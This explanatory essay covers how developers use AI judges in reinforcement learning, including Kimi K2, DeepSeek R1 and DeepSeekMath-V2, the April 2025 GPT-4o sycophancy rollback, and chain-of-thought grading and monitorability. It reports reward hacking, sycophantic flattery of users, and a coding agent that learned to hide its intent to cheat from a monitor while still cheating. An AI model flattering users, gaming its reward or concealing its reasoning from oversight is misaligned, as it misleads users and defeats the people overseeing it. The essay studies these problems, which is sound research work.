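Moonshot AI tried to keep a model's judgments of its own answers accurate by retraining the judge as the model changed. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes using one model as both actor and critic. The actor writes several answers to an open-ended prompt, and the critic compares them in pairs using written rubrics. Moonshot first trained the critic on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it also trained the critic on the actor's latest answers to problems with checkable results, so the critic's judgments should keep up as the actor changes.

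This addresses the mismatch that Whitehouse and colleagues found when a judge had trained on another model's answers. But it depends on skill at judging mathematics or code carrying over to judging prose. A critic can learn from failed unit tests that a confidently presented program was wrong, but not whether a recruiter would prefer the warmer of two application letters. The Kimi Team argues that the checkable tasks ground the critic's more subjective judgments, but doesn't compare this critic with one that stayed fixed, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

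One set of rubrics covers general qualities such as clarity and relevance, and people wrote others for particular kinds of task. Another set is meant to prevent reward hacking. It forbids the actor to open with praise for the user or the question, or to explain why its own answer is good, both of which could raise the judge's score without improving the answer.

Rules like these block only tricks that someone has already noticed. They can also create new biases, and the Kimi Team acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident-sounding answers even when the question is ambiguous. For Kimi K2.5 (2026), the team extended model-written judgments to more kinds of task. It also used several alternative rubrics to make the generator less likely to overfit one set of preferences.

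### How far DeepSeek trusts its judges

For a later model, R1, DeepSeek's researchers limited how long the generator could train against a judge. Their first experiment, R1-Zero, used checkable problems and no learned reward models, because they expected large-scale reinforcement learning to exploit such models. R1 also needed to be helpful in ordinary conversation, so they added reward models, but only in the final stage of training.

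The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in *Nature*, reports that the preference data for its helpfulness reward model came from DeepSeek-V3, which compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. The researchers averaged the verdicts, discarded pairs with only a small difference in score, and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. This left 66,000 training pairs. V3 and R1 share a base model, so the judge was closely related to the generator.

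The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but the researchers used preference rewards only in the last 400 because they found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on competitive programming problems fell. This is among the more believable results in the developers' reports, since a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own method. The drop in programming performance shows that the model's reasoning got worse, but it doesn't show whether people liked the chat answers more or less.

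In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University trained a 27-billion-parameter judge to write principles for each question, criticise the answers against them, and then give scores. The training rewarded scores that agreed with existing preference labels. At test time, the judge can repeat this process and add up the scores. One round gives each answer between 1 and 10 points, while 32 rounds give it between 32 and 320, which separates answers that would otherwise tie. The judge was less accurate without the principles, but the tests didn't measure how well it trains a generator.

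DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) was trained on general tasks with rewards from a judge that writes out its assessments, using a separate rubric for each prompt. The developers also merged the training for reasoning, tool use and human preferences into one stage. Better judges may have made R1's short final phase unnecessary, or the checkable tasks in the mixture may limit the damage a bad judge can do. Training with the old judge on the new mixture could distinguish between these explanations.

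*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of self-judging, for mathematical proofs. A proof can reach the right conclusion by faulty steps, so an answer key isn't enough. Experts first scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to predict their scores and describe the flaws. The verifier could still predict the right score while describing a flaw that didn't exist. The researchers trained a second model to check whether the criticisms were sound, and used that model's judgments in the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as judged by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

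The generator then wrote proofs and assessed them itself. Its reward, for a correctly formatted response, was

$$0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

where $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_{\text{self}}$ measures how accurate and well founded the self-assessment is. Suppose the proof is worthless. If the model claims that it is perfect, it earns nothing, but if it correctly explains what is wrong, it earns 0.24. A sound proof with a sound self-assessment earns 1. The model can therefore gain by recognising its errors, but gains much more by avoiding them.

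The researchers based the first verifiers on scores from human experts. In the last two rounds, they replaced the experts with repeated automatic checks and counted a proof as flawed only when enough checks confirmed the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding user feedback doesn't necessarily correct a reward signal. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't say whether that primary signal came from people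 or models.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but harmless changes can add up. In an invented example, a user describes a weak business plan, and the generator can either answer frankly or flatter the user.

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. Moving 20% of the weight to users' ratings leaves the frank answer ahead, but a second change of the same size, for 40% in total, puts the flattering answer ahead, and training then reinforces flattery.

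OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Those user trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. They relied on the same kind of signal as the new reward, so a model that had learned to exploit that signal would tend to do well in them. The same difficulty arises when a gold-standard model shares the training judge's errors. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

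A thumbs-up records what a user thought of one reply. In its first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone might enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant and regret trusting that praise a year later. OpenAI also noted that one default personality can't suit all 500 million weekly users.

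The episode is good evidence that users' approval can diverge from what they want in the longer run. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs data caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI published no version of the update without that data and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also does not show that a model's preferences would have been safer. After the rollback, OpenAI planned to test for sycophancy directly and to let human testers' concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good.

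### Whether graders should read the reasoning

When a reasoning model cheats on a coding task, its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, may include a plan to cheat. A grader that penalises the plan can teach the model either not to cheat or to cheat without writing the plan down. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding agent for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The agent learned to hide the intention and still cheated at a significant rate.

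OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's guidelines include keeping automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning and tuning them to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A grader can do both, because it can penalise cheating that shows up in the model's actions or output without seeing the model's reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the full set of guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out, but not enough to make a sufficiently advanced model safe.

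OpenAI had already done something similar in deliberative alignment. Guan and colleagues showed the judge the generator's reasoning when selecting examples for the generator to imitate, but hid it during reinforcement learning to reduce the risk of encouraging deceptive reasoning. The first stage still shapes how the generator reasons, since it copies reasoning that the judge approved, but that stage doesn't repeatedly reward it for finding new reasoning that satisfies the judge.

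DeepSeek chose differently for R1. It scored helpfulness on the final answer only, but scored safety on the reasoning as well, to catch harmful content anywhere in the output. Users of an open-weight model can read its reasoning, which is a reason to keep harmful instructions out of it. But this training may also remove signs of harmful intent that a monitor could have used.

Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning has proved difficult. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, draws on Anthropic's own disclosures. While Anthropic was training Claude Mythos, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had affected far fewer Opus 4.6 training episodes. Redwood argues that Anthropic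 should have changed its procedures after that earlier error. The 8% figure does not measure how much the exposure changed the model's reasoning, which would require training the model again without the error.

Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers studied two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI now evaluates how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour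 both during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
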